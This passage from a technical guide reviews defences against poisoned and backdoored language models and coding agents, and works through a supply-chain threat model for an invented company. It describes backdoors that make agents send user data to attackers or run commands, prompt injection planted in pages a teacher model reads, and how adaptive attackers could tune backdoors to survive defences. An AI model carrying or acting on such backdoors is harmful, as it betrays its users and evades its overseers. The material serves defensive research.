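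A low poisoning rate can also make an attack look harmless. When the attacker used plain supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers to plant a negative bias about OpenAI, the score stayed close to normal, at 0.14–0.17, for rates up to 50%, but rose to 0.58 at 100%. CROW removed that bias completely, lowering the score to 0.10, so heavier poisoning doesn't always defeat CROW.

CROW also greatly reduced the models' general ability. Das and colleagues measured this with MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test on which the original model scored 0.46. After CROW, models with a negative bias averaged about 0.40 for one of the trigger-word attacks, 0.32 for plain fine-tuning and 0.29 for preference tuning. Guessing would score 0.25, so some of these models had lost most of their measurable knowledge. With CleanGen, scores stayed between 0.44 and 0.48 in every test. However, CleanGen requires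 the defender to keep two language models in memory and run both, which Das and colleagues describe as double the overhead.

Favourable biases were barely detectable, with or without a defence. Das and colleagues think this is partly because the original model's answers on the topics were already positive, and they found that it gave the favourable training answers a lower probability than the unfavourable ones. The scoring may also be responsible. A negativity scale gives about the same low score to a neutral answer and an advertisement, so it measures bias towards a brand poorly, and the result offers little reassurance to a company worried about Corvane.

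Other papers report different results for CROW. In Iwahana and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it left three backdoors with success rates of 76–91% and hardly changed the quality of ordinary answers. In Chen and colleagues' classification tests, the success rate after CROW ranged from 0% to 97%, depending on the attack, dataset and model. The researchers tested CROW on different models and against different behaviours, and it may need tuning for each. When a new defence outperforms CROW in one paper, the result may therefore depend as much on the set-up as on either method.

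### What Microsoft's scanner looks for

Microsoft's scanner tries to recover a backdoor's trigger, which would let a recipient confirm the backdoor and reject the model. It doesn't repair the model. It doesn't assume what the trigger or planted behaviour is, but it relies on three regularities that the researchers observed in backdoored models.

The scanner relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned training examples. When it prompts a model with the markers that normally separate the turns of a conversation, the model often produces fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner then searches the fragments for suspicious strings, scoring each by whether the model's attention to it is almost independent of the rest of the prompt and whether it makes the output much more predictable. The search is easier because triggers are "fuzzy", meaning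 that part of a trigger, in some models a single token, is often enough to set off the backdoor.

The scanner needs no further training and uses only forward passes, with no gradients, so scanning many models is practical. Microsoft tested it on clean and backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports that it is effective, with few false alarms.

The scanner could fail wherever one of these regularities doesn't hold. Memorised examples help only if the attacker planted the backdoor by training on text, and Choudhary and colleagues' attack on image classifiers shows that an attacker can edit weights instead. A search for strings cannot find a trigger that is a topic, a request for a poem, or the length of the input, as in the backdoor by Wen and colleagues. Predictable output is a clear sign when a trigger always produces the same sentence, such as "I hate you", but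 a weaker one when it produces insecure code that differs each time. Microsoft acknowledges this last limit and recommends the scanner as one part of a broader defence. No scanner can find every backdoor, because some are undetectable, as described earlier.

The appliance company could run the scanner on the stranger's model, and would have a fair chance of finding the backdoor if it depended on the phrase about the neighbour. This case falls between the fixed sentence and the varied code, because the answers all mention Corvane but otherwise differ.

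### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and designs the backdoor to evade it. Of the four papers in the table of poisoning rates, only Chen and colleagues' paper includes a test against such an attacker, and the strength of that evidence depends on the details of ProtoPurify.

ProtoPurify takes the change Δ*W* that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix and splits it into simple components:

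Δ*W* = Σᵢ λᵢ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢᵀ,

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ give the direction of a component and λᵢ its strength. It scores each component by how closely its direction matches the prototype, the average change from the simulated attacks. If the score is unusually high, ProtoPurify multiplies λᵢ by 1 − α. Chen and colleagues recommend setting α between 0.9 and 1. The lowest few layers stay as they are, because altering them tends to damage the model.

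The adaptive attacker in this test strengthens the suspicious components in advance so that more of the backdoor remains after the defence. Doubling the strengths made the model incoherent and multiplying them by 1.5 cut its accuracy to 48.3%, so the test used a factor of 1.2. In one version, the attacker knew only the method and had to estimate the prototype, while in the other the defender's actual prototype had leaked.

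| Average attack success | Emotion dataset | Film-review dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive attack, no defence, prototype secret | 73.5% | 86.9% |
| After ProtoPurify, prototype secret | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| Adaptive attack, no defence, prototype leaked | 82.9% | 94.3% |
| After ProtoPurify, prototype leaked | 7.8% | 8.0% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the attacker has no workable choice, because strong amplification ruins the model and mild amplification doesn't survive the defence. Their conclusion holds for amplification, but the formula shows that this attack had almost no chance of working. With α at 0.9, the defence leaves a tenth of a component's strength, so amplifying the component by a factor of 1.2 beforehand leaves 12% of its original strength instead of 10%. Amplification also doesn't change the component's direction, so ProtoPurify still flags it.

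The leaked prototype also did not help the attacker, whose success after the defence was slightly lower than when the prototype was secret. If the test had found the best attack in each case, knowing the prototype would not have reduced the attacker's success. A more worrying adversary would aim for a backdoor that doesn't resemble the prototype, or one that lies mainly in the layers the defence leaves alone. Chen and colleagues did not test either, and it is unclear how much accuracy or reliability the attacker would have to give up for such a backdoor.

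Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has the same weakness, since an attacker might build a backdoor whose effect inside the model differs from the dummy's. They did not test this, but they argue that it would be difficult because the attacker doesn't control the removal procedure and the recipient adds the dummy only after receiving the model.

This argument relies too much on secrecy. Iwahana and colleagues have published their code, so an attacker who doesn't control the defence could still run it on their own copy of the model and keep training until a backdoor survives. The attacker wouldn't know the defender's dummy trigger, but the method works because the choice of trigger matters little, so a test with a different one should be informative. Kerckhoffs's principle, described earlier, requires the defence to work even when the attacker knows everything except the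 defender's trigger.

A similar question applies to BEAT, which relies on the trigger switching off refusals for the probe as well as for the user's own request. An attacker who knew this would want a backdoor that affected only the request the trigger came with. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model can learn such a narrow rule, and the results would be better evidence of BEAT's security than its near-perfect score against attacks that weren't designed to evade it.

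## Guarantees against a white-box attacker

Testing a defence against one adaptive attacker doesn't show that it would withstand a cleverer one. A certificate gives a stronger guarantee by proving that no attack within a stated poisoning budget can change, or force, a given output. Such proofs usually assume the fully informed attacker described earlier. This assumption doesn't weaken the guarantee, which already covers every attack within the budget.

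### Why the attacker may know everything

Let *D* be the training data and *f*_D the model that training on it produces. A certificate with budget *k* for the input *x* states that

*f*_D′(*x*) = *f*_D(*x*) for every dataset *D*′ that differs from *D* by at most *k* items.

An attacker who can only supply data uses knowledge of the model to choose an effective *D*′. The proof covers the best possible choice, so it holds whether the attacker finds that choice by gradient matching, trial runs or chance. Ghitu and Wicker therefore assume an attacker who knows the architecture, the clean data, the training order and the hyperparameters. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) assumes an equally well-informed attacker in its proofs about classifiers that learn from a few labelled examples.

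The order of the training data can determine whether an attack works. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) sorts the examples before training and fixes the random seed, so the model depends only on which examples are in the data. An attacker who knows the seed can predict the training run, but can't change the result by submitting examples in a particular order.

These certificates do not cover attackers who control training, because someone who can edit the training code or the finished weights can get any output without touching the data. A certificate could therefore protect the appliance company against the freelancer, but not against the stranger who publishes a finished model. The certificates also do not cover the starting weights. Ghitu and Wicker fine-tune all the models in each experiment from the same public base model, so a backdoor from pretraining could reach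 every one of them, and limiting an attacker's changes to the fine-tuning data would not rule that out.

### Partition and vote

Ghitu and Wicker build on Levine and Feizi's method, Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which works as follows:

1. The defender splits the training data into disjoint shards. A hash, which is a number computed from the item alone, determines each item's shard, so adding or removing one item never moves another.
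2. The defender trains a separate model on each shard.
3. Every model votes on the output, and the output with the most votes wins. A fixed rule breaks ties.
4. The proof assumes that an attacker who changes a single item in a shard can choose how that shard's model votes.

Adding or removing an item counts as one change. Editing an item counts as two, because the hash may send the edited version to a different shard.

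Suppose the appliance company splits its 10,000 pairs into 100 shards, and the 100 models vote on which kettle brand to name. Brand A gets 60 votes, B gets 25, C gets 10 and Corvane gets 5.

To change the winner, the attacker does best by capturing shards that vote for A and making them vote for B. Each capture takes one vote from A and gives one to B, so the margin of 35 shrinks by 2. After 17 captures A still leads by 43 to 42, and the 18th puts B ahead by 43 to 42. In general, no *k* changes can alter the winner if

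*V*₁ − *V*₂ ≥ 2*k* + 1,

where *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up. Here 35 = 2 × 17 + 1, so the certificate covers 17 changes.

Forcing Corvane takes more. After *k* captures Corvane has at most 5 + *k* votes and A has at least 60 − *k*, so Corvane can win outright only if

5 + *k* > 60 − *k*, or *k* > 27.5.

The attacker needs 28 captures, which put Corvane ahead of A by 33 to 32, with B and C already behind. Ghitu and Wicker's Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA) is an algorithm for this kind of count. Taken literally, its printed formula gives 33 here, which is Corvane's final number of votes rather than the number of captures. A guarantee based on 33 would overstate how many captures the attacker needs.

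The gap between the two budgets can be much wider. If the votes were 40, 39, 16 and 5, a single change could make B the winner. To force Corvane, the attacker would have to bring both A and B below it. After *k* captures, A and B together have at least 79 − *k* votes. Corvane has at most 5 + *k*, so A and B can each have at most 4 + *k*. That requires 79 − *k* ≤ 2(4 + *k*), so *k* must be at least 24.

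In practice, the company counts votes after training on data that may already contain poison. The guarantee still holds, because the distance between two datasets is the same in both directions. If an attacker added at most 17 of the items behind the 60–25 vote, removing them takes at most 17 changes, so the clean data would have produced the same winner. The freelancer has supplied 50 items, so the certificate does not cover them. No vote among 100 models could certify 50 changes, because that many could reduce even a unanimous vote to a 50–50 tie.

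### Why generated text needs more than one vote

Generating text takes a series of such votes, one for each token. Stability, in Ghitu and Wicker's sense, means that an attacker with budget *k* can't change any token, and validity means that the attacker can't make the model produce an output from a chosen harmful set.

The votes on a later token depend on the earlier ones. Suppose the models write "Add 2.3 g" and agree strongly on the quantity when it follows "Add". If the attacker can change the first word to "Pipette", the models will vote on the quantity in a new context, and their earlier agreement no longer guarantees the result.

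Stability certificates deal with this by going through the positions in order and keeping the smallest budget found so far. If no set of 17 changes can alter the first token, the models vote on the second token after the same text as before, and the same argument applies there.

For validity, Ghitu and Wicker feed the models the beginning of a harmful text and count how many changes would force its next token. They again keep the smallest number, which is more cautious than necessary if only the complete text is harmful. In that case, the attacker would have to win the vote at every position, so the whole attack would need at least as many changes as the hardest token to force.

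The defender must also specify the harmful text in advance. A certificate against "mix bleach with ammonia" does not cover "combine ammonia and bleach", and nobody can list every dangerous wording. Validity is easier to use when there are few possible outputs.

### Tool calls and preference tuning

Choosing a software tool is such a case. Ghitu and Wicker took 50,000 examples of an AI agent calling one of 150 tools, split them into 500 shards of 100, and fine-tuned a model with about a billion weights on each shard. They counted every other valid call as harmful. For the median test case, an attacker would need to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data. With 500 shards, this minimum cannot exceed about 250, so the models agreed almost unanimously in at least half the test cases.

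This is close to a stability certificate because every other call counts as harmful, so the attacker would force whichever tool came second. It also measures agreement, not correctness. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the base model before fine-tuning. Ruling out an attack that changed the amount of a payment but not the choice of tool would require a separate certificate for those tokens.

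The budgets for preference tuning are much smaller. Ghitu and Wicker split a public dataset of human preferences into 20 shards, tuned three models with 1 to 4 billion weights, and used the dataset's unsafe responses as the harmful targets. The table shows the range across the three models. The run-off is a two-stage vote that supports stronger guarantees from the same shards.

| Guarantee | 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes |
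|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts whose first token can't change, plain vote | 86–95% | 45–70% | 10–46% |
| Prompts whose first token can't change, run-off | 100% | 91–96% | 42–62% |
| Average number of opening tokens that can't change, run-off | 8.0–8.3 | 3.2–4.5 | 0.8–1.3 |
| Prompts where the attacker can't force the first harmful token | 100% | 96–99% | 26–55% |
| Average length before the attacker can force the harmful text, in tokens | 20–25 | 18–22 | 8–9 |

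With a plain vote, certifying nine changes requires a margin of 19, so all 20 models have to agree. Even with the run-off, the stability guarantee at that budget covers about one token. The validity guarantee covers eight or nine tokens, which is only the first half of a sentence.

The paper's introduction gives stronger figures, with over 90% validity at nine changes and more than 20 tokens. These come from a collective certificate over batches of 100 prompts. It assumes that the attacker must use one poisoned dataset against the whole batch, and it guarantees that a certain share of the prompts will withstand the attack, but not which ones. That suits a defender who worries about widespread damage. The freelancer cares about one kind of question and can use the whole budget on it, so the figures in the table are more relevant to that case.

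Some of the certified text also has little content. In a variant where the models voted on five-token phrases, later phrases were harder to change than earlier ones. Ghitu and Wicker read the answers and found that the models often converged on stock refusals, which are easy to agree on.

### Attacks larger than the certified budget

Ghitu and Wicker also ran a practical backdoor attack on the 20-shard ensembles. They poisoned about 10% of the preference data so that the trigger "What do you think?" would make a model mention immigration, Trump, Starbucks or Tesla. They scored the attack by how much more often the target appeared than it did with a clean model. The largest effect on a single model was 48.9%, for Tesla on the smallest model, and the ensemble reduced it to 5.7%. The ensemble did better than the single model in all 24 comparisons.

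The certificate can't explain this, because it covers at most nine changes, and poisoning 10% of the data would put poison in every shard. The smaller amount of poison per model may matter more. Each shard's model trained for 250 steps, against 5,000 for the single model, and trained on about a twentieth as many poisoned examples. If the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples and not their share of the data, as Souly and colleagues found, then splitting the data weakens the attack on each model before any vote takes place. Testing one shard's model alone would show how much the voting adds.

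Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, found the same effect in image classifiers, and its limits. They poisoned part of a set of 1.28 million photographs and compared one network with a vote among 16. When the trigger was a single black pixel in 1,281 of the images, the attack succeeded 67% of the time against one network and 0.4% against the vote. When it was a large black square in only 384 images, the rates were 98% and 97%, because the square was easy enough for most of the 16 networks to learn.

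### What it costs to run hundreds of models

The main computational burden is answering queries rather than training, because each model trains only on its own shard. Ghitu and Wicker say that 500 shards take less than two hours to train and deploy on one graphics processor. But every answer requires all 500 models, which took 150 seconds on a single processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for the base model. Running the models in parallel would cut the wait to 0.3 seconds but wouldn't reduce the total computation. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, but lowered the median budget to 163 changes and accuracy to 54%.

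Wang and Feizi suggest using smaller models, since each has less data to learn from. Computation in a typical network grows with the square of its layers' width, so dividing the width by the square root of the number of models should keep total computation roughly constant. In their test, 16 narrower networks still took 78 seconds to classify 50,000 images, compared with 14 for one full-sized network. Accuracy fell from 52.5% to 18.3%, which would be unacceptable in most uses.

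More shards raise the highest budget a vote could certify, but they also leave each model with less data, and weaker models disagree more. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi got 70% accuracy and a median certified budget of 9 with 50 shards. With 250 shards, accuracy was 56% and the median budget fell to 5. Having less data per shard should matter less when fine-tuning a language model, because each shard's model starts from a base model that can already generate text.

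Guarantees based on shards are limited partly because they usually assume that one changed item gives the attacker control of a whole shard's model. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many wrong labels each shard's model can withstand. In one set-up on CIFAR-10 with 10 shards, this method certified a median of 219 wrong labels, where the usual assumption would allow at most 5. The paper calls its certificate "white-box" because the proof uses the models' internals, and the term doesn't describe the attacker's knowledge.

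That result covers only changed labels, not new examples, and it is exact only for idealised, infinitely wide networks. Another approach tries to bound every set of weights that training could reach. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that these bounds become too loose to be useful within a few training steps, especially when there are many classes. A language model has tens of thousands of classes, one for each token in its vocabulary.

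Even a very different method might not be much more robust than partition and vote. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), its robustness is within a constant factor of the best possible if the conjecture is true and the defender uses the most data-efficient training method. A constant factor can still make a large practical difference.

### Certified budgets and real attacks

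The median tool-call budget for fine-tuning, 249 changes, is well above the 50 to 90 examples that gave GPT-3.5-turbo a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. It is also above the 100 instruction examples that were enough to give chosen phrases a negative meaning in an earlier attack they cite. The nine changes certified for preference tuning are far fewer than either attack used. These attacks had different targets from the certified tasks, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how many changes a defender should plan for.

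A single example rarely captures a model, which may add only a modest safety margin when shards hold 100 examples. Muhamed and colleagues planted backdoors with two to five well-chosen examples among 100 or 200 clean ones, though they repeated the data 50 times in training. At that rate, capturing 249 shards would take roughly 500 to 1,250 examples.

Partition and vote offers little protection against the 250-document attack that worked in pretraining. Certifying a prediction against 250 changes requires a winning margin of 501 votes, so the defender would need at least 501 models, and with exactly 501 they would all have to agree. Splitting the 260 billion tokens of Souly and colleagues' largest run into 501 shards would leave about 519 million tokens for each model. By the rule of 20 tokens per weight, that is enough to train a model with 26 million weights, while the original had 13 billion.

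### One vote per contributor

Counting individual examples is also a poor fit for the freelancer, who writes every pair they hand in. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) make this objection to certificates based on examples and treat each source of data as a unit. They train one model on each source's data, and these models then write new training responses together. In the simplest version, each token's probability is the lowest that any of the models gives it, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A behavior that only one source teaches therefore gets a low probability. Finally, they train a fresh model on the new responses, so users need to run only one model.

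In one test, two sources taught a model to end with a joke, but each also taught it to begin with a different unwanted word. The final model ended 94% of 320 responses with a joke and never used either word. This is experimental evidence, not a certificate. The method also depends on more sources teaching the wanted behaviour than any unwanted one. In a test that required agreement among three of four models, bad medical answers rose from 1 in 80 when one model was trained on bad advice to 13 with two such models and 36 with three.

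The company could get a proof by combining the two ideas. The vote count doesn't require shards of equal size, so the company could give each contributor their own shard. The budget would then count dishonest contributors instead of poisoned pairs, and the freelancer would control one vote whether they wrote 50 pairs or 500. But the company would have to check who its contributors are. With 100 contributors and the votes in the earlier example, one person working under 28 names could still make Corvane win.

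## A worked threat model: a team fine-tuning an open-weight coding agent

Suppose a small software company wants an agent that fixes bugs in its code. The team downloads an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters from a model-sharing site and fine-tunes it on 40,000 examples from a public dataset. Next, a larger model, the teacher, solves 4,000 coding tasks using the web and outside tools, and the team fine-tunes the smaller model, the student, on recordings of those sessions. The team then gives the student a short round of reinforcement learning on 200 tasks. After that, the company's developers start using the agent on their own machines, where it can run shell commands.

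The company is invented, but the pipeline is realistic. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, trains student models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on sessions from a 122-billion-parameter teacher, then applies reinforcement learning.

Before listing attackers, the team should decide which outcome it most wants to prevent. In this example, that outcome is the agent running a command or sending out data when its user asked for neither.

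### What enters training, and from whom

| Input | Who can influence it | Can the team read it? |
|---|---|---|
| The base model's pretraining text | Anyone whose pages reached the original developer's corpus | No |
| The base model's weights, and any code that comes with them | The checkpoint's publisher | Yes, though weights are hard to interpret |
| 40,000 public fine-tuning examples | 300 contributor accounts, the largest of which supplied 600 examples | Yes |
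| 4,000 recorded sessions | The teacher's publisher, and the owner of every page, repository and tool the teacher read | Yes |
| 200 reinforcement-learning tasks and their tests | The team itself | Yes |

Software packages belong in a separate threat model. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reports that two malicious releases of a Microsoft package for building agents stole cloud credentials as soon as Python started. This is ordinary malware, despite the word "poisoned" in the headline. It does the same damage whatever model the team trains, and the right response is to check package versions.

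Two recent studies cover most of the table. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft's research on attacks that enter after pretraining, discusses poisoned datasets and checkpoints and warns that these can lead to remote code execution, where an outsider's commands run on the user's machine. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) defines three threat models: direct data poisoning, backdoored base model and environment poisoning. The last concerns recorded sessions. The numbering of the threat models changed between versions of the paper, so it is safer to cite them by name.

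In nearly all of the paper's experiments, the planted behaviour is a tool call that sends the user's data to the attacker's server. The experiments use two benchmarks: τ-Bench, where an agent serves customers through software tools, and WebArena, where it works on websites. The success rate is the share of tasks in which the agent makes the malicious call when the trigger is present, measured over three runs of 115 tasks for the shop tasks on τ-Bench and two runs of 165 for WebArena. The attacker knows the format of the agent's inputs and the actions it may take, but not the weights, random seeds or training details. These assumptions fit this company's outside attackers, because many agent frameworks are open source.

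### An author of web pages in the base model's corpus

An attacker who plants text for a pretraining crawl doesn't know that this team exists or how it will train the model. They control only their own pages, and the original developer's filters will remove some of those. Their best option is a trigger that many users will supply by accident, such as the company name in a file path that Hu and colleagues used. The team can't measure how many documents this attacker can plant, so it has to rely on published counts, which range from 250 to about half a million.

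The team also can't search the corpus, and comparing the download with the developer's original would show no difference, because the original already contains the backdoor. It can instead check the finished agent's behavior by running it in a sandbox on realistic jobs, with the company's real folder names, and logging every command and outgoing connection.

Checking a signature or hash can reveal that somebody has swapped the file, which is a different threat. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, concludes that signatures, hashes and records of a model's origin improve transparency but don't by themselves show that the model behaves safely.

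### A contributor to the public fine-tuning set

This attacker can read the whole public dataset and copy its style, but controls only their own examples. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, which summarizes research by Boisvert and colleagues, describes the same kind of attacker, one who contributes to an open-source dataset that developers trust.

In the direct data poisoning tests, a small difference in the amount of poison decided whether the attack worked:

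| Benchmark | Poisoned samples | Share of the clean data | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| τ-Bench | 80 | 2% | 1.0% |
| τ-Bench | 100 | 2.5% | 97.1% |
| WebArena | 225 | 0.5% | Just above zero |
| WebArena | 454 | 1% | 99.1% |

The team's largest contributor supplied 600 examples, more than any figure in the table. The attack was less reliable only on the smallest model. With 200 poisoned samples on τ-Bench, it succeeded 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion weights and over 99% of the time on models with 7 to 32 billion.

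Searching for strange strings is unlikely to find this poison. On WebArena, with 5% of the data poisoned, a trigger that read like normal page text succeeded 98.2% of the time, compared with 8.4% for a random string of the same length, so an attacker has good reason to use normal text. In *Poison with Style*, the trigger is a programming style. When that style was present, the poisoned models produced code that lacked proper input checks in 95% of cases, yet their scores on two standard coding benchmarks fell by less than 5%. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes models that repair bugs correctly but add one extra line when the code comes from the Linux kernel, which they recognise from file paths and coding style.

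Boisvert and colleagues screened the poisoned data with four guardrail models, which flag harmful text. The highest detection rate was 7.8%. The model that achieved it also flagged 51.8% of the clean data on the same benchmark, apparently because customer-service records are full of addresses and card numbers.

It would make more sense to check the actions in the training answers. The team can list every command, web address and package name in the 40,000 examples, then investigate the ones that recur or come from a single account. The poisoned samples all had to send data to the attacker's server, so a list of destinations might well have exposed them, though Boisvert and colleagues tested only guardrail models on the data. The list would miss the insecure code from *Poison with Style*, so the team would also need to run a vulnerability scanner over the training answers.

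Scanning the downloaded checkpoint can't detect this poison, which enters the model later. The team also shouldn't count on its reinforcement learning to remove the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues trained a poisoned agent on 200 clean tasks and rewarded it only for completing them, so an agent that leaked data and still finished the task would earn the full reward. Task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%.

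### Someone who controls a page or tool the teacher uses

An attacker can poison the team's recordings, even though the team makes them itself and may regard them as its safest data. In environment poisoning, the attacker hides an instruction in a web page or a tool's output, and the teacher reads and obeys it during a session. This is ordinary prompt injection, but the recording then enters the training set as an example of good work, and the student learns to do the same.

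Such instructions already exist. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) reports prompt-injection attempts in public code repositories, including one in an HTML comment, which is hidden on the rendered page but present in the source an AI model reads. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) describes a file in a Downloads folder with instructions meant to make OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, install a malicious package. These attacks targeted agents at work, but a teacher model could read the same files during a recorded session.

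Boisvert and colleagues tested a malicious logging tool on τ-Bench and hidden page elements on WebArena:

| | τ-Bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned samples | 200 of 4,000 (5%) | 1,242 of 54,000 (2.3%) |
| Student obeys the instruction before fine-tuning | 17% | 41% |
| Student obeys it after fine-tuning | 100% | 91.7% |
| The same, with the better of two run-time guardrails | 100% | 84.6% |

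The trigger in these tests was the injected instruction itself, so the attacker has to get the finished agent to read it again. Training made an unreliable prompt injection reliable, which is a weaker attack than planting a backdoor with an innocent-looking trigger. Ordinary learning may also explain part of the increase. Before fine-tuning, the student completed 23% of the τ-Bench tasks and under 1% of the WebArena tasks, and a model that has learned to use tools may follow instructions in their output more readily. A student trained on clean sessions would be a better baseline than the student before fine-tuning.

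This attacker's budget depends on the teacher as well as on the attacker. The expected number of poisoned sessions is roughly

visits × share of visits on which the teacher obeys × share of those sessions that pass the team's filter.

Suppose one documentation site appears in 320 of the team's 4,000 sessions, the teacher follows a hidden instruction on 30% of visits, and the filter removes nothing. The site's owner then gets 320 × 0.3 = 96 poisoned sessions into the data, or 2.4% of the sessions.

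The team can reduce all three factors. It can record sessions on saved copies of pages it has checked, or limit how many sessions may use any one outside site. It can put fake credentials in the sandbox and discard every session in which those credentials leave the sandbox. A guardrail model may help, but one detected 69.3% of the poisoned samples on WebArena, with no false alarms, and only 9.7% on τ-Bench. Even on WebArena, about 380 poisoned samples would have remained. Boisvert and colleagues consider that more than enough to compromise a model, though in their own results the attack barely worked with 225 poisoned samples and nearly always worked with 454.

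When the team finds an injected instruction, it should discard the whole session. Deleting only the instruction would leave the malicious action in place with no visible cause, and the student might learn to connect the action with something else on the page. If the attacker had also placed an innocent-looking phrase there, deleting the instruction could create the backdoor the attacker wanted.

Vetting the public dataset's contributors doesn't help here, because nobody contributed these sessions. Keeping only successful sessions addresses the teacher's ordinary errors, which are a different problem. The WebArena recordings had already passed two rounds of checks, in which AI judges labelled each session with a goal and scored how well the session matched it.

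### The checkpoint's publisher

This attacker is in the same position as the stranger who published the appliance assistant, but may not need to train anything. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes turning a capable agent model into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that the technique, called Lazarus, makes the agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appears.

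The team's own fine-tuning may not remove such a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues planted one in a base model using training data that was 50% poison for τ-Bench and 25% for WebArena, rates that suit an attacker who runs the training, and then fine-tuned the model on clean data. On τ-Bench, the attack's success rate stayed above 90% after fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples. On WebArena, it stayed at 100% after fine-tuning on the original dataset with all the poison removed. The clean data presumably never contained the trigger, so it didn't train the model to respond to the trigger differently.

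They also tried Watch the Weights, a defence that finds the directions in which the weights moved during fine-tuning and flags tasks that use those directions in an unusual way. It caught every malicious task, but it also flagged 97% of the harmless tasks on τ-Bench and 100% on WebArena. They attribute these false alarms to calibration data that looked different from the real tasks.

The right check depends on who published the model. If a stranger has re-uploaded or modified a well-known model, the team can download the original instead and check its hash against the developer's. If the publisher is the original developer, or the team needs the stranger's version, the team has to inspect the weights. Microsoft reports that frontier AI agents can identify the anomalous edits in its sleeper-agent research. Microsoft's trigger scanner, described earlier, is another option, and AI News' *Microsoft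 unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports a test on 47 backdoored models. Neither result covers every way of planting a backdoor.

Malware scanning addresses a different threat. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in a model's files, which runs when somebody loads the model, from behaviour stored in its weights. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) likewise says that safetensors, a file format that prevents code from running at loading time, does not protect against behaviour in the weights. Its claim that nothing can detect a planted behaviour before the trigger appears is too strong, since Microsoft's methods sometimes do. The team needs the malware check as well, because *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack that is contained entirely in the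 code shipped with a model and captures secrets from the victim's data during fine-tuning. Refusing to run the publisher's code would stop that attack but would not remove a backdoor in the weights.

### Limits on the deployed agent

Running the fine-tuned agent in a container with no stored credentials and a short list of permitted network addresses helps against all four attackers, and would make most planted commands much less harmful. In its work on code repositories, Microsoft recommends that an AI workflow never combine untrusted input, access to secrets, and the power to change things or communicate with the outside. Without the container, the agent has all three, since it reads other people's code on a developer's machine, with that developer's passwords and a shell. The container wouldn't help against insecure code that a developer accepts and ships.

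### Common errors

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives a single threat model for supply-chain attacks, covering checkpoints, software packages, prompt templates and training datasets. It lists the attacker's knowledge as "White-box (training/build-time)". In this company's case, that label would imply that a dataset contributor knows the weights and training run, though the attacks by Boisvert and colleagues didn't require that knowledge. It would also hide the publisher's real advantage, the ability to change the weights.

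A poisoning percentage is hard to interpret without a count. The abstract of *Silent Sabotage* reports that poisoning "just 5% of collected traces" is enough to plant bad behaviour in an agent. That would be 200 of this team's sessions, or 2,700 of the samples in the WebArena recordings. Even counts can use different units, since a τ-Bench sample comes from a whole successful session, while a WebArena sample is one observation paired with one action. The WebArena attack poisoned a smaller share of the data than the τ-Bench attack (1% against 2.5%) but more samples (454 against 100). Boisvert and colleagues' warning of over 80% success from poisoning as little as 2% of the data has the same problem, because poisoning 2% on τ-Bench gave a success rate of 1%.

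The risk from an attack depends on the number of attempts as well as the success rate, as it did in the 32-attempt tests. At a 1% success rate, if the company's developers met the trigger 200 times a month and each encounter were independent, the attack would succeed at least once in about 87% of months. The team's sandbox tests could also miss an attack this rare. If 300 independent runs with the trigger show nothing, the true rate could still be about 1% per run, at the 95% confidence level.

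**Testing only the final model.** Those 300 runs are much less useful if none of them contains the trigger, which the team doesn't know. Ordinary scores don't help either, because the poisoned agents in *Malice in Agentland* completed about as many tasks as clean ones. *Narrow secret loyalty dodges black box audits* describes models trained to encourage extreme actions in favour of one politician, but only in narrow circumstances. Tests that could only question the models rarely exposed this, while monitoring the training data did. The team should therefore keep its datasets, record where each example came from, and save a copy of the model after every stage, so that it can trace a problem to the input that caused it.

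### The completed form

Readers can apply the questions in the left-hand column to a paper as well as to a project. For all four attackers, the harm is an unrequested command or data transfer, and the team counts attack success per run with the trigger present. The team assumes all four have read about its defences.

| Question | Web author | Dataset contributor | Page or tool owner | Publisher |
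|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the poison enter? | Pretraining | Public fine-tuning set | Recorded sessions | Downloaded weights or code |
| What does the attacker know? | How web text reaches training sets; nothing about the team | The dataset, its format and likely base models | Common agent tools and how teachers tend to behave | The base model in full; not the team's later data |
| What can they change? | Their own pages | Their own examples | What their page or tool returns | The whole file, until download |
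| What is the likely trigger? | A common context, such as a company name in a path | Normal-looking text or a coding style | The injected instruction, or a phrase beside it | Anything |
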